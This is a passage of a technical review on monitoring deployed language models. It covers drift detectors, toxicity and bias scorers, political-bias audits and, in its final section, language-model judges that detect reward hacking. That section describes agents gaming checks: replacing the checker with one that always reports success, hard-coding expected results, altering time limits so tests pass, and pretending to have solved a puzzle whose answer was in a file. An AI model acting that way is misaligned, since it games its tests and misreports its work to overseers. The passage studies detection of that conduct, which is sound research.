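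Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked the formula with 10,000 simulated pairs of samples and got an average PSI of 0.0183, close to the formula's 0.0180. The paper states a sample size of 500, but the formula gives 0.0180 for samples of 1,000 and 0.036 for samples of 500. They recommend at least 400 observations in both samples and an expected count of at least five in every bin. For smaller samples, they suggest merging bins or using a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the baseline and the window together and counts how often the shuffled data differ as much as the real data.

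Singh advises using PSI only with more than about 200 rows. This prevents most false alarms, but a fixed threshold of 0.2 is then too high to detect small changes. For a 5% false alarm rate on one column with ten bins, the threshold should be about 0.34 with 50 rows and 0.034 with 500.

The same figures apply to text if a node sorts the toxicity scores of 50 or 500 independent replies into ten equally common bins.

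### Detecting a change in age

Singh then added drift by gradually raising the ages in the data over ten days, by a total of 5, 10, 15 or 20 years, and left the other columns unchanged. The table gives the share of those ten days on which each detector raised an alarm, with 200 rows of data a day.

| Rise in age | KS | PSI | LSDD | Adversarial validation | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30% | 40% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
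| 10 years | 68% | 66% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 years | 86% | 74% | 64% | 28% | 0% |
| 20 years | 90% | 84% | 74% | 46% | 0% |

KS was the best choice overall. It took an average of 7.4 days to raise its first alarm for the smallest change and 2.0 days for the largest. PSI was faster for the smallest change, at 5.2 days, but gave eight times as many false alarms.

MMD never detected the drift, so its low false alarm rate doesn't show that it works well. Singh blames the default settings of its similarity rule. Unscaled data may also have contributed, since the dataset includes a column of census weights in the hundreds of thousands and Singh doesn't mention rescaling the columns. Without rescaling, a difference of 20 years in age would hardly affect the similarity of two rows. An engineer who uses MMD on embeddings should therefore check that it detects a known change before trusting it.

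The experiment favours detectors that examine one column at a time, because only one column changed. A change in the relationship between columns could leave each column's distribution the same, and KS would then miss it.

### The Bonferroni figures

Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms but also reduced detection somewhat. The paper's tables don't support this. For KS, LSDD and MMD, the false alarm counts are identical with and without the correction at every window size, and the table of detection rates has no corrected results. Singh also gives the wrong corrected threshold, 0.007, which would be right for seven columns. For 14 columns, it should be 0.05 divided by 14, or 0.0036.

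A possible explanation is that Singh accidentally reported a stricter setting as the standard one. MMD and LSDD compare whole rows, so each makes one test a day and needs no correction for 14 columns. At the 5% level, each should have raised about 75 false alarms over the 1,500 simulated days at all window sizes. MMD raised 9 and LSDD raised 17, much closer to the 10 or 11 expected at 0.7%. KS raised 11, although 14 independent tests at the 5% level would give a false alarm on about half of all days. If Singh did use a stricter setting, an engineer who runs these tests at 5% should expect many more false alarms than the paper reports. The finding about PSI isn't affected, because that detector used a fixed threshold.

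### Drift in a language model's choices

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on language models that choose from a list of options, such as the possible topics of a news story. They used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each stream began with 200 ordinary items, then had 200 more, of which a quarter, half or all came from a changed source.

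Saeed and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it would raise an alarm on at most 5% of 200 simulated streams without drift. On new streams without drift, the false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10%. They describe their calibration as somewhat optimistic. But the 12 rates, for six detectors on two models, average 5.2%, so much of the spread may be due to chance.

When all the later items came from a different field, such as questions from bank customers, most detectors raised an alarm in at least 94% of streams, after an average of 6 to 22 items. The exception was a CUSUM on the entropy of the model's choices, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the options. This CUSUM detected the change in only 33% of streams for the smaller model and 6% for the larger.

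The results reversed when the items came from the same field but some topics became much more common than others. Detectors that used the model's confidence or embeddings found this change in at most 1% of streams, because each item still looked normal. A chi-square test on how often the model chose each option found the change in 95% of streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger, after about 36 items.

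These detection rates don't show which changes were harmful. The smaller model's accuracy was about 79% on ordinary items and 19% on the bank questions, so an alarm there would be valuable. The changed mix of topics did not reduce accuracy, so although the chi-square test correctly detected a change in the outputs, an engineer who investigated would have found nothing to fix.

### Moving a threshold to another model

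*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each on 30 conversations of 100 turns. At each turn, the user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked a question with one correct answer.

When the models received the whole conversation so far, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. Quality measures that can be computed without knowing the correct answers gave little warning. Between the first five turns and the last 20, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while the similarity of its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Its coherence score, which falls when one step of the reasoning contradicts the next, dropped only from 0.54 to 0.47, since a model with the wrong stock count can still reason from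 it consistently. The decline also began at the first turn, so a monitor had no earlier period to use as a baseline.

Şenol also ran a version in which a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state. Average accuracy after turn 20 was 65% to 71% and changed mainly at the scheduled shifts in question difficulty, which made this version a fairer test of drift detectors. Each model had 18 conversations with scheduled changes and 12 stable ones. Şenol developed the detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models.

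CUSUM, applied to average accuracy over the last 20 turns, caught 6 of the 18 drifting conversations for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma within 33 turns of a change. A simpler rule, a threshold on coherence relative to the baseline, raised an alarm in 11 of 18 for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma. It also raised false alarms in 6 of Llama's 12 stable conversations and 3 of Gemma's 12. For Llama, the rule was hardly better than chance, since it flagged 61% of drifting conversations and 50% of stable ones. It was more informative for Gemma, though its false alarm rate of 25% was five times the target.

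Part of the failure came from the CUSUM monitor's design, which could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes began at turn 34. In a later analysis, Şenol used the first 30 turns as a fixed baseline and again set the thresholds on GPT-4o-mini. CUSUM on accuracy then caught 13 of 18 drifting conversations for GPT-4o-mini, 14 for Llama and 15 for Gemma. The false alarm rate still didn't transfer from GPT-4o-mini to Llama, with none in GPT-4o-mini's 12 stable conversations but 3 in Llama's. The accuracy rule also relied on the correct answers, which a monitoring node usually lacks. CUSUM on coherence, which doesn't need them, caught only 5 of the 18 for GPT-4o-mini, 5 for Llama and 8 for Gemma.

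One of Şenol's other detectors, ADWIN, never raised an alarm because the program left out part of ADWIN's formula. Correcting the error did not change the study's conclusions. In deployment, though, engineers could easily have taken the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing had drifted.

These results are a good reason to set thresholds again whenever a developer replaces the model. That is inconvenient, because a monitor is most useful just after an update. The engineers would need to run the new model on recorded conversations before the launch, check the quality of its answers and use the accepted ones as the new baseline.

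### How much one conversation can show

A single conversation may be too short to distinguish drift from chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a monitor makes one check on 20 answers with a 5% false alarm rate. Şenol calculates the smallest drop in accuracy that it could detect with 80% probability:

(1.645 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.50)/√20 = 0.24.

Here 0.40 and 0.50 are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop, and the other two numbers come from the normal distribution. Accuracy would have to fall from 80% to 56% for the monitor to detect the drop. If the monitor checks after every turn from 34 to 100 and divides the 5% among those checks, the smallest detectable drop rises to 38 percentage points.

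The detectors in Şenol's simulations did even worse. With one conversation, they needed a drop of about 50 points to reach 80% detection, but the scheduled changes in the real data were 10 to 30 points. Combining the answers from six conversations at the same turn reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10. A node that reads many users' conversations can combine answers this way, as long as the problem affects many of them at once.

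In the real data, CUSUM on groups of six conversations detected all three kinds of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma. It also raised a false alarm in one of Gemma's two stable groups. Two groups are too few to estimate a false alarm rate. Even if none of the 12 stable conversations raised an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 22%, with 95% confidence.

Şenol's tasks involve arithmetic and keeping track of quantities, so the figures may not apply to open conversation. The tested models are also older or smaller than the best available. A newer one, Gemma 4 31B, was too accurate for even the hardest level of the test, which suggests that stronger models would not decline so quickly on these tasks.

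### Monitors with a lifetime limit on false alarms

Farran's e-process monitor, PITMonitor, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. One test used 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them, which is consistent with the guarantee. It eventually detected the change in all the others.

The competing detectors ran with a software library's default settings, and four of them raised a false alarm before the change in more than 90% of streams. Better settings might have helped, so the result is stronger evidence against the defaults than against the methods.

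ADWIN raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. For a gradual change, it raised an alarm after an average of 27 observations, compared with 189 for PITMonitor. But if ADWIN's false alarms continued at the same rate, the chance of at least one would pass 5% after about 14,000 observations. The shop's node, which scores 500 replies an hour, would reach that number in little more than a day.

Zhang and colleagues tested their monitor, called prediction-powered risk monitoring, on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, the monitor received one question with its correct answer and 15 questions with answers from another model. The researchers added harder questions from step 200. The model's average error since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a version that used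 only the correct answers.

The extra 15 questions per step therefore shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220. A better labelling model helped more. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller and an improved setting, the alarm came at step 450 on average. False alarms stayed below the target, but the main experiments used a generous target, a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A limit of 5% would have made the monitor slower.

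### What simulated drift leaves out

In a simulation, researchers know when the change began and that nothing changed before it, so they can measure detection delays and count false alarms. This is hard with live data because nobody may know whether an alarm was correct. Simulations also make it easy to spot obvious faults, such as a PSI threshold that is too low for the window or a detector that never raises an alarm.

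These tests are less reliable for predicting the false alarm rate in use. Singh's windows were random samples from one table, so they had no weekly pattern. The shop's customers may ask about deliveries on Monday and gift ideas on Saturday, and a detector with few false alarms in Singh's test could raise one every weekend. Farran acknowledges a similar limitation, since the simulated data were stable by design before each change. False alarm rates from such tests are probably best treated as minimums.

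The detection rates depend on the changes the researchers chose. Singh made people up to 20 years older, and Zhang and colleagues picked questions that another model had already answered wrongly. Neither choice shows how often a deployed chatbot drifts or what its drift looks like, so an engineer can't use these experiments to calculate the precision of the alarms.

The engineer can get a more relevant estimate by running the monitor on the shop's own records from an accepted period. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no higher than the 0.27% of the 3-sigma rule, the engineer would need about 1,100 independent windows without an alarm, or 46 days of hourly checks. The engineer can then alter some of the recorded replies, for example by inserting a wrong refund policy into one in 50, and count how many windows pass before the monitor raises an alarm.

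## Experiments on monitors of toxicity and bias

A drift detector compares numbers that another program supplies. In a node that watches for toxicity, that program is usually a classifier, a model trained on texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless. The classifier's errors therefore limit what the node can detect, however good the detector's statistics are.

### From text to score

Detoxify, a free classifier that many researchers use, splits a text into tokens, passes them through a neural network and converts the result into a score from 0 to 1. Guard models, which are language models trained to judge other models' inputs and outputs, produce a word instead. Llama Guard begins its reply with "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability of that first token as the score. If the network gives "unsafe" a raw score of 2, "safe" a raw score of 0 and other tokens almost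 no probability, the probability of "unsafe" is e²/(e² + e⁰), or 0.88.

A toxicity score of 0.88 doesn't necessarily mean the text has an 88% chance of being toxic, because that chance also depends on how common toxic texts are where the monitor is used. Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was for years the standard tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it, and point out that Jigsaw adjusted its scores to a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.9 really meant a 90% chance in that collection, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, the odds for a reply with the same score are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a chance of about 8%.

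A classifier can also rank texts well but give confidence scores that don't match how often it is right. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found this in Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate guard models it tested. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports that Detoxify gives a wide range of toxic texts almost the same score, just below 1. A node that tracked the average Detoxify score would hardly react if a chatbot's insults turned into threats.

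### Moving the threshold

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, measured the tradeoff between false positives and missed cases on phishing emails, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer. A stricter threshold cut the false positive rate from 4% to 0.8%, but recall, the share of phishing emails caught, fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. If 200 of 10,000 emails are phishing, the stricter threshold prevents about 314 false alarms and misses about 13 more phishing emails. Precision, the share of flagged emails that are phishing, rises from 32% to 69%. Setting a toxicity monitor's threshold involves the same tradeoff, but a missed threat may do far more harm than a missed insult.

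The threshold can also change how large the difference between two models looks. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a method for calculating how likely a model is to break a rule, and uses it to count how many of 318 prompts carry a risk of a toxic continuation. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B were practically tied, with 243 and 245 risky prompts, when a Detoxify score above 0.4 counted as toxic. At a threshold of 0.8, Llama had 201 and Qwen had 230.

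### DriftGuard

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor for a moderation classifier that detects toxic user comments. Users invent new slang and pick new targets, so a classifier that once worked may start to miss abuse. DriftGuard compares each new batch of comments with a reference batch, using five monitors that together track seven quantities. If any of the seven crosses its threshold, DriftGuard retrains the classifier.

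In one test, the classifier was trained on older comments from Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites, and then classified 6,500 comments from 2017. In the other, it was trained on comments that Jigsaw had collected and then classified 3,000 from DynaHate, a dataset for which people wrote examples that are hard for classifiers. The table shows the change from the reference batch.

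| Monitor | What it compares | Human labels? | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General drift | Short character sequences (Jensen–Shannon distance) | No | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Identity harm | Share of comments that attack an identity group | Yes | 0.005 | 0.033 (alarm) | No labels |
| | Average identity-attack score | Yes | 0.01 | 0.031 (alarm) | No labels |
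| Uncertainty | Average entropy of the classifier's verdicts | No | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.219 (alarm) |
| Toxic risk | Average toxicity score | No | 0.03 | −0.001 | 0.141 (alarm) |
| | Share of comments classified as toxic | No | Not stated | −0.001 | 0.165 (alarm) |
| Missed toxicity | Share of all comments that are toxic but missed | Yes | 0.005 | 0.012 (alarm) | 0.131 (alarm) |

The general drift monitor raised no alarm either time, while others did, so Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring general drift is not enough. For DynaHate, this result depends heavily on the threshold, because general drift reached 0.280 and a threshold of 0.25 would have triggered an alarm.

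The Civil Comments test is more convincing, since general drift was far below its threshold while attacks on identity groups had clearly increased. But only the monitors that use human labels detected the shift. Uncertainty and toxic risk, which need no labels, barely changed. A node without people to label samples would have missed the shift even with all of DriftGuard's other monitors.

Xin and colleagues did not compare two batches from the same period, so their experiment gives no false alarm rate. Their figures allow an estimate for one monitor. In the DynaHate test, missed toxic comments made up 15.9% of the new batch, 13.1 percentage points more than in the reference batch, so the reference share was 2.8%. If two batches of 3,000 comments both have a true share of 2.8%, the standard deviation of the difference between them is 0.43 points. The threshold of 0.5 points is 1.2 standard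 deviations, so the difference would exceed it by chance in about 12% of checks. Including the other six thresholds, the overall false alarm rate would be at least that high.

Each retraining used 800 comments, chosen mainly because the classifier had misjudged them or was unsure about them. Recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. However, the reported accuracy and recall imply that the share of harmless DynaHate comments wrongly flagged also rose, from 63% to 71%. After retraining, the classifier's accuracy on DynaHate was about 60%, compared with 55% for flagging every comment.

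It is also unclear whether retraining on difficult comments worked better than retraining on random ones. After retraining on 800 random comments, half of them toxic, the reported recall on Civil Comments was 85.0%, and missed toxic comments were reported as 5.0% of all test comments. About half of the test comments were toxic, so a recall of 85.0% would mean missing about 7.5% of the total. At least one of the reported figures must be wrong if both come from the same test comments, as the paper states. The difficult comments were the better choice if the recall is right, but the random ones were if the 5.0% is right. The DynaHate results have the same inconsistency.

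DriftGuard monitors what users write and how well a classifier performs on it, whereas an alignment monitoring node monitors what a model writes. Much of DriftGuard's design would still work if a shop gave it the chatbot's replies instead of users' comments. The monitors of general drift, uncertainty and toxic risk would run as before, but the other two would need someone to label a sample of replies. Retraining would improve the classifier but not the chatbot. It would also change the scores, so the engineers would have to rescore the baseline replies before comparing new ones with them.

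### When the scorer changes without notice

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how scores changed after the owner of a scoring service retrained it without telling everyone. They took RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 text fragments that Perspective had scored by September 2020, and sent the same texts to Perspective again in February 2023. The number of prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They call this a 49% drop, but the counts give 46%.

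The updates also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 models by how often Perspective rated their text toxic, but HELM had scored the models at different times. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts when HELM was only about six months old, and 24 models changed rank. One of them, OpenAI's text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd.

A similar update could hide a real problem from the shop's node, which has a baseline of about 5 nasty replies in every 500. If a new version of the scorer flagged 46% fewer of the same replies, the expected count would drop to 2.7. If the chatbot then started giving twice as many nasty replies, the count would return to about 5, and the node would report that everything was normal.

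The remedy takes little effort. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. The shop's node could do this every day with its 2,000 baseline replies. Since those texts don't change, any systematic change in their scores must come from the scorer.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare its successors with it. Among the faults they list is that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 80 words. This matters especially for chatbots, because an insult after that point in a reply would not have affected the score.

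The alternatives have weaknesses too. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service offers a model name that always points to the latest version, so the model doing the scoring may change. Hartmann and colleagues advise new projects to use open models with clear version numbers. A copy that engineers run on their own computer stays the same until they replace it.

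### Whose idea of toxicity

A toxicity classifier learns the judgments of the people who labelled its training data. Jigsaw's public definition called a comment toxic if it was disrespectful, rude or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for labellers counted a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Jigsaw also did not document who the labellers were, so outsiders can measure the classifier's biases but cannot trace their causes.

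Some of those biases are large. In Jigsaw's own early tests, sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored high for toxicity. Later studies found that Perspective flagged African-American English too often and missed hatred that was only implied. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A node that relied on such a scorer would be more likely to wrongly flag a chatbot for answering customers in African-American English, and to miss one that insults them in Hindi.

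Better labels wouldn't remove every disagreement. If five out of ten people find a chatbot's joke about vegans toxic, any single label will contradict half of them, and another ten people might split eight to two. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want a toxicity score to reflect how much people agree, rather than how confident the model is. Engineers could then send disputed replies to a person and leave the clear cases to the node.

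### Comparing groups

To measure bias, an engineer can compare outcome rates in the records, such as the shares of men and women whose job applications a model recommends. A gap may come from the model or from differences between the applicants. The engineer can instead send the model the same application under two names, so that any systematic difference in the answers must come from the names.

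Even matched prompts produce some differences by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites measurements from 2023 in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contradicted their earlier answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats, although the version had not changed. At 7%, about 7 of 100 matched pairs would get different answers even if the names had no effect. The direction of the differences is what indicates bias. If the man does better in four of the seven pairs and the woman in three, there is no sign of bias. If the same sex does better in all seven, the probability of a result that one-sided by chance is 1 in 64.

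The best-known threshold for outcome rates is the four-fifths rule from US guidelines on hiring. It treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. The rule doesn't account for sample size, so its false alarm rate depends on how many cases the monitor has. The table gives the probability that two groups with identical true rates break the rule by chance.

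| True rate in both groups | 100 cases per group | 1,000 cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 11% | Below 0.0001% |
| 10% | About 59% | About 10% |

If the model's true recommendation rate were 50% for both groups, a node that applied the rule every month to 100 cases per group would raise at least one false alarm in about three out of four years. At a rate of 10%, most of these checks would raise a false alarm.

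With large samples, the rule misses real gaps instead. If a model recommends 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule, although the difference is 3.6 sigma. The result also depends on which outcome the engineer counts. If a chatbot wrongly refuses 1% of men's requests and 3% of women's, it answers 99% and 97%, a ratio of 0.98, so it passes the rule even though it refuses women three times as often. As with the PSI, it is better to choose a tolerable gap and then test whether the observed gap exceeds it by more than chance would explain.

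### OpenAI's measurement of political bias

Political bias is harder to reduce to a rate, because an answer can be slanted in many ways. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (9 October 2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, a neutral question asks what role the US border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while a charged one asks why the military isn't defending the country from an invasion.

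A language model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing a political question without good reason

The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was greatest on charged prompts, especially liberal ones. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, did not score zero.

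OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The estimate is hard to interpret because those responses include recipes, homework and computer code, and OpenAI does not say what share concerned politics. If 1% did, up to 1% of the political responses could have shown signs of bias, and if only 0.1% did, up to 10% could have.

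Grader errors matter a great deal at such low rates. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 unbiased responses would produce a measured bias rate of 0.01% even if no response were biased, while one that missed most subtle bias would make the rate look too low. GPT-5 thinking was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. OpenAI used the reference answers to check the grader but did not publish an error rate for it.

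Other graders might have given different results. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 to check the company's automated graders, which were versions of Claude, on 250 prompts. GPT-5 and the Claude graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

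Human raters may disagree with both. In research summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Users' impressions and a grader's list of faults measure different things, so this finding does not directly contradict OpenAI, and a company could improve its score on one without improving the other.

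An audit's result depends on its questions as well as its graders. The Political Compass Test, which many researchers have used on language models, measures agreement with 62 statements. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) classified 36 of them as right-wing and 20 as left-wing, so a model that rejected every statement would look left-leaning. The paper also found that models adapt their answers to the kind of person they infer is asking, so an audit partly measures the model's guess about the auditor.

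### Bias over time

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use AI hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether such a result stays valid that long. Facchini had language models decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much. In the comparisons over time, the pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied. Each model answered 5,400 prompts per run, with 36 names.

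GPT-4.1 was the only model still available under the same name a year later. It gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than others in September 2025 and €12,966 more in September 2026. An advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but none had clearly changed on its own once Facchini allowed for the small number of names and for testing nine effects. A repeat after five weeks gave almost the same advantage for elite universities, which makes random variation a less likely explanation for the yearly change. But Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew substantially within five weeks, so other models may not be as stable as GPT-4.1 over the same period.

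A monitor can miss growing bias if it measures the wrong outcome. Among founders who received money, the advantage of an elite university fell from €30,435 with DeepSeek's old model to €9,403 with its newer one, so a monitor of investment sizes would have recorded less bias. But the gap in the share of founders who received any money grew from 7 percentage points to 33. Facchini doesn't claim that favouring elite universities is unfair, since investors may have good reasons for it. A preference for one sex could move from one outcome to another in the same way.

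New versions of a model aren't reliably less biased. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four families of small open models, three generations of each, on truthfulness, bias and toxicity. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 expected by chance, and bias scores were the most volatile. On BBQ, a set of questions that tempt a model to answer with a stereotype, Qwen's accuracy rose from 41% to 65%, then fell to 43%. These figures come from modified benchmarks with 200 questions each, so they aren't comparable with published scores. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) asked five generations of OpenAI models to invent characters and also found no steady improvement. Some stereotypes that had weakened came back in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

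Checking a model only when a new version comes out would miss changes that happen at other times. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one part of a model's tendency to favour "yes" or "no" halved in seven weeks, although the model's recorded name stayed the same.

Daily measurements give a better idea of ordinary variation. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations to rate 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. The difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger between consecutive days, which Vasilyev attributes mostly to the new random order of the actions each day. For four of the five configurations, it grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points over the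 following 24 days. Shuffling a monitor's questions could therefore produce a change that looks like a month of drift.

All five configurations rated the actions of Obama and Biden positively on average and those of both Trump administrations negatively. This agreement doesn't show whether the ratings are biased. The models may have learned the same slant from similar data, or the actions may have deserved the ratings.

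## Experiments on detecting reward hacking from transcripts

Toxicity can be detected from the wording of a reply, but detecting reward hacking requires checking whether the model did the task or got the score without doing it. A monitor therefore usually needs a transcript of what the model wrote and did. Early detectors compared probabilities instead of reading text.

### Distance from a trusted policy

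In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained systems with nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. Larger models often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of the nine cases, the true reward fell suddenly once the model passed a certain size. One example is the blocked slip roads described earlier, where small models let the cars merge and only large ones held them back.

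A monitor has no gradual trend to extrapolate when a change is sudden. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector could find the bad systems without knowing the true reward. They gave it a trusted policy, a system whose behaviour people had checked and accepted. The detector ran an unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities the two policies gave to each action in the same situation.

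They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence and with a version of the Hellinger distance, ½ Σ (√q − √p)². In the earlier chatbot example (refusals up from 5% to 8%, hedges up from 15% to 17%, compliance down from 80% to 75%), both come to 0.0025, so it isn't surprising that the two measures often agreed. The detector then took either the average distance over the run or the range (the largest distance minus the smallest). The table gives the AUROC for each combination tested.

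| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the junction | 16 (9) | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 89% | 89% | 74% |
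| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45% | 60% | 88% |

No detector worked in every environment, and an engineer would not have known in advance which one to use. In the COVID environment, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence did worse than chance, while the range of the Hellinger distance did well. The problematic COVID policies imposed restrictions earlier, so they may have disagreed strongly with the trusted policy on a few days and hardly at all on the rest, a difference that an average over 200 steps would dilute.

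The samples were also tiny. In the top row, an AUROC of 81% means the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly, and random scores would do at least as well about 9% of the time. Pan and colleagues also reported the best F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of bad cases caught). In that row it was 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

Laidlaw and colleagues later explained that these detectors are weak partly because policies with similar actions can lead to very different situations. The detectors also need the probability of every possible action under both policies, but a transcript contains only the actions the model took. Most recent monitors therefore use a language model to read and judge the transcript.

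### RH-Detect

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking, totaling 92,761 entries. The main experiment used 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets, about half of which contained a hack. Six language models judged the transcripts without extra training. Each judge received the transcript but not its source or label, explained its reasoning and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that the model had hacked. A full run with one judge cost less than $5, or about a tenth of a cent per transcript.

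The table uses a threshold of 50 for every judge. MALT and TRACE are the two datasets in which agents use tools over many steps.

| Judge | AUROC | False positive rate | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 93.1% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 93.4% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 9.4% | 91.7% | Not compared | Not compared |
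| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 86.1% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 75.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

Grok's figures cover only 4,602 transcripts because its provider withdrew it before the tests on MALT. GPT-5 Nano gave high scores to many honest transcripts, so a higher threshold would reduce its false positives. As with drift detectors, a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

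The four strongest judges with full coverage were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on tool use, almost entirely because they missed more hacks. The published figures imply that Gemini caught about 94% of the hacks in the other datasets but only about 66% of those in MALT and TRACE, while its false positive rate stayed about the same.

The drop seems to come mainly from TRACE. All 407 transcripts that Quan and colleagues classify under deception are from MALT, which has only 419. The four judges were right on 90% to 92% of those 407, so their accuracy on TRACE must have been only about 65% to 75% to produce the combined results. Tool use alone therefore can't explain the gap. Quan and colleagues warn that the datasets also differ in length, format, types of hack and how people labelled them.

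The experiment left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens. All 153 of these came from MALT and made up more than a quarter of that dataset. The results therefore don't show how well the judges would detect reward hacking in an agent's longest transcripts.

### Results by type of hack

Quan and colleagues sorted the transcripts into five types of hack:

- **Reward tampering:** the model replaces the function that checks its answer with one that always reports success.
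- **Style gaming:** the model fills a recommendation letter with superlatives because the scorer counts positive words.
- **Deception:** the model finds the answer to a word puzzle in a file and pretends to have worked it out.
- **Evaluation gaming:** the model writes the expected results into its program instead of calculating them.
- **Environment exploitation:** the model changes a time limit so that a slow program passes its test.

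The table gives accuracy on both the hacks and the honest transcripts assigned to each type.

| Type | Transcripts | Qwen Flash | Gemini | Maverick | Scout | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
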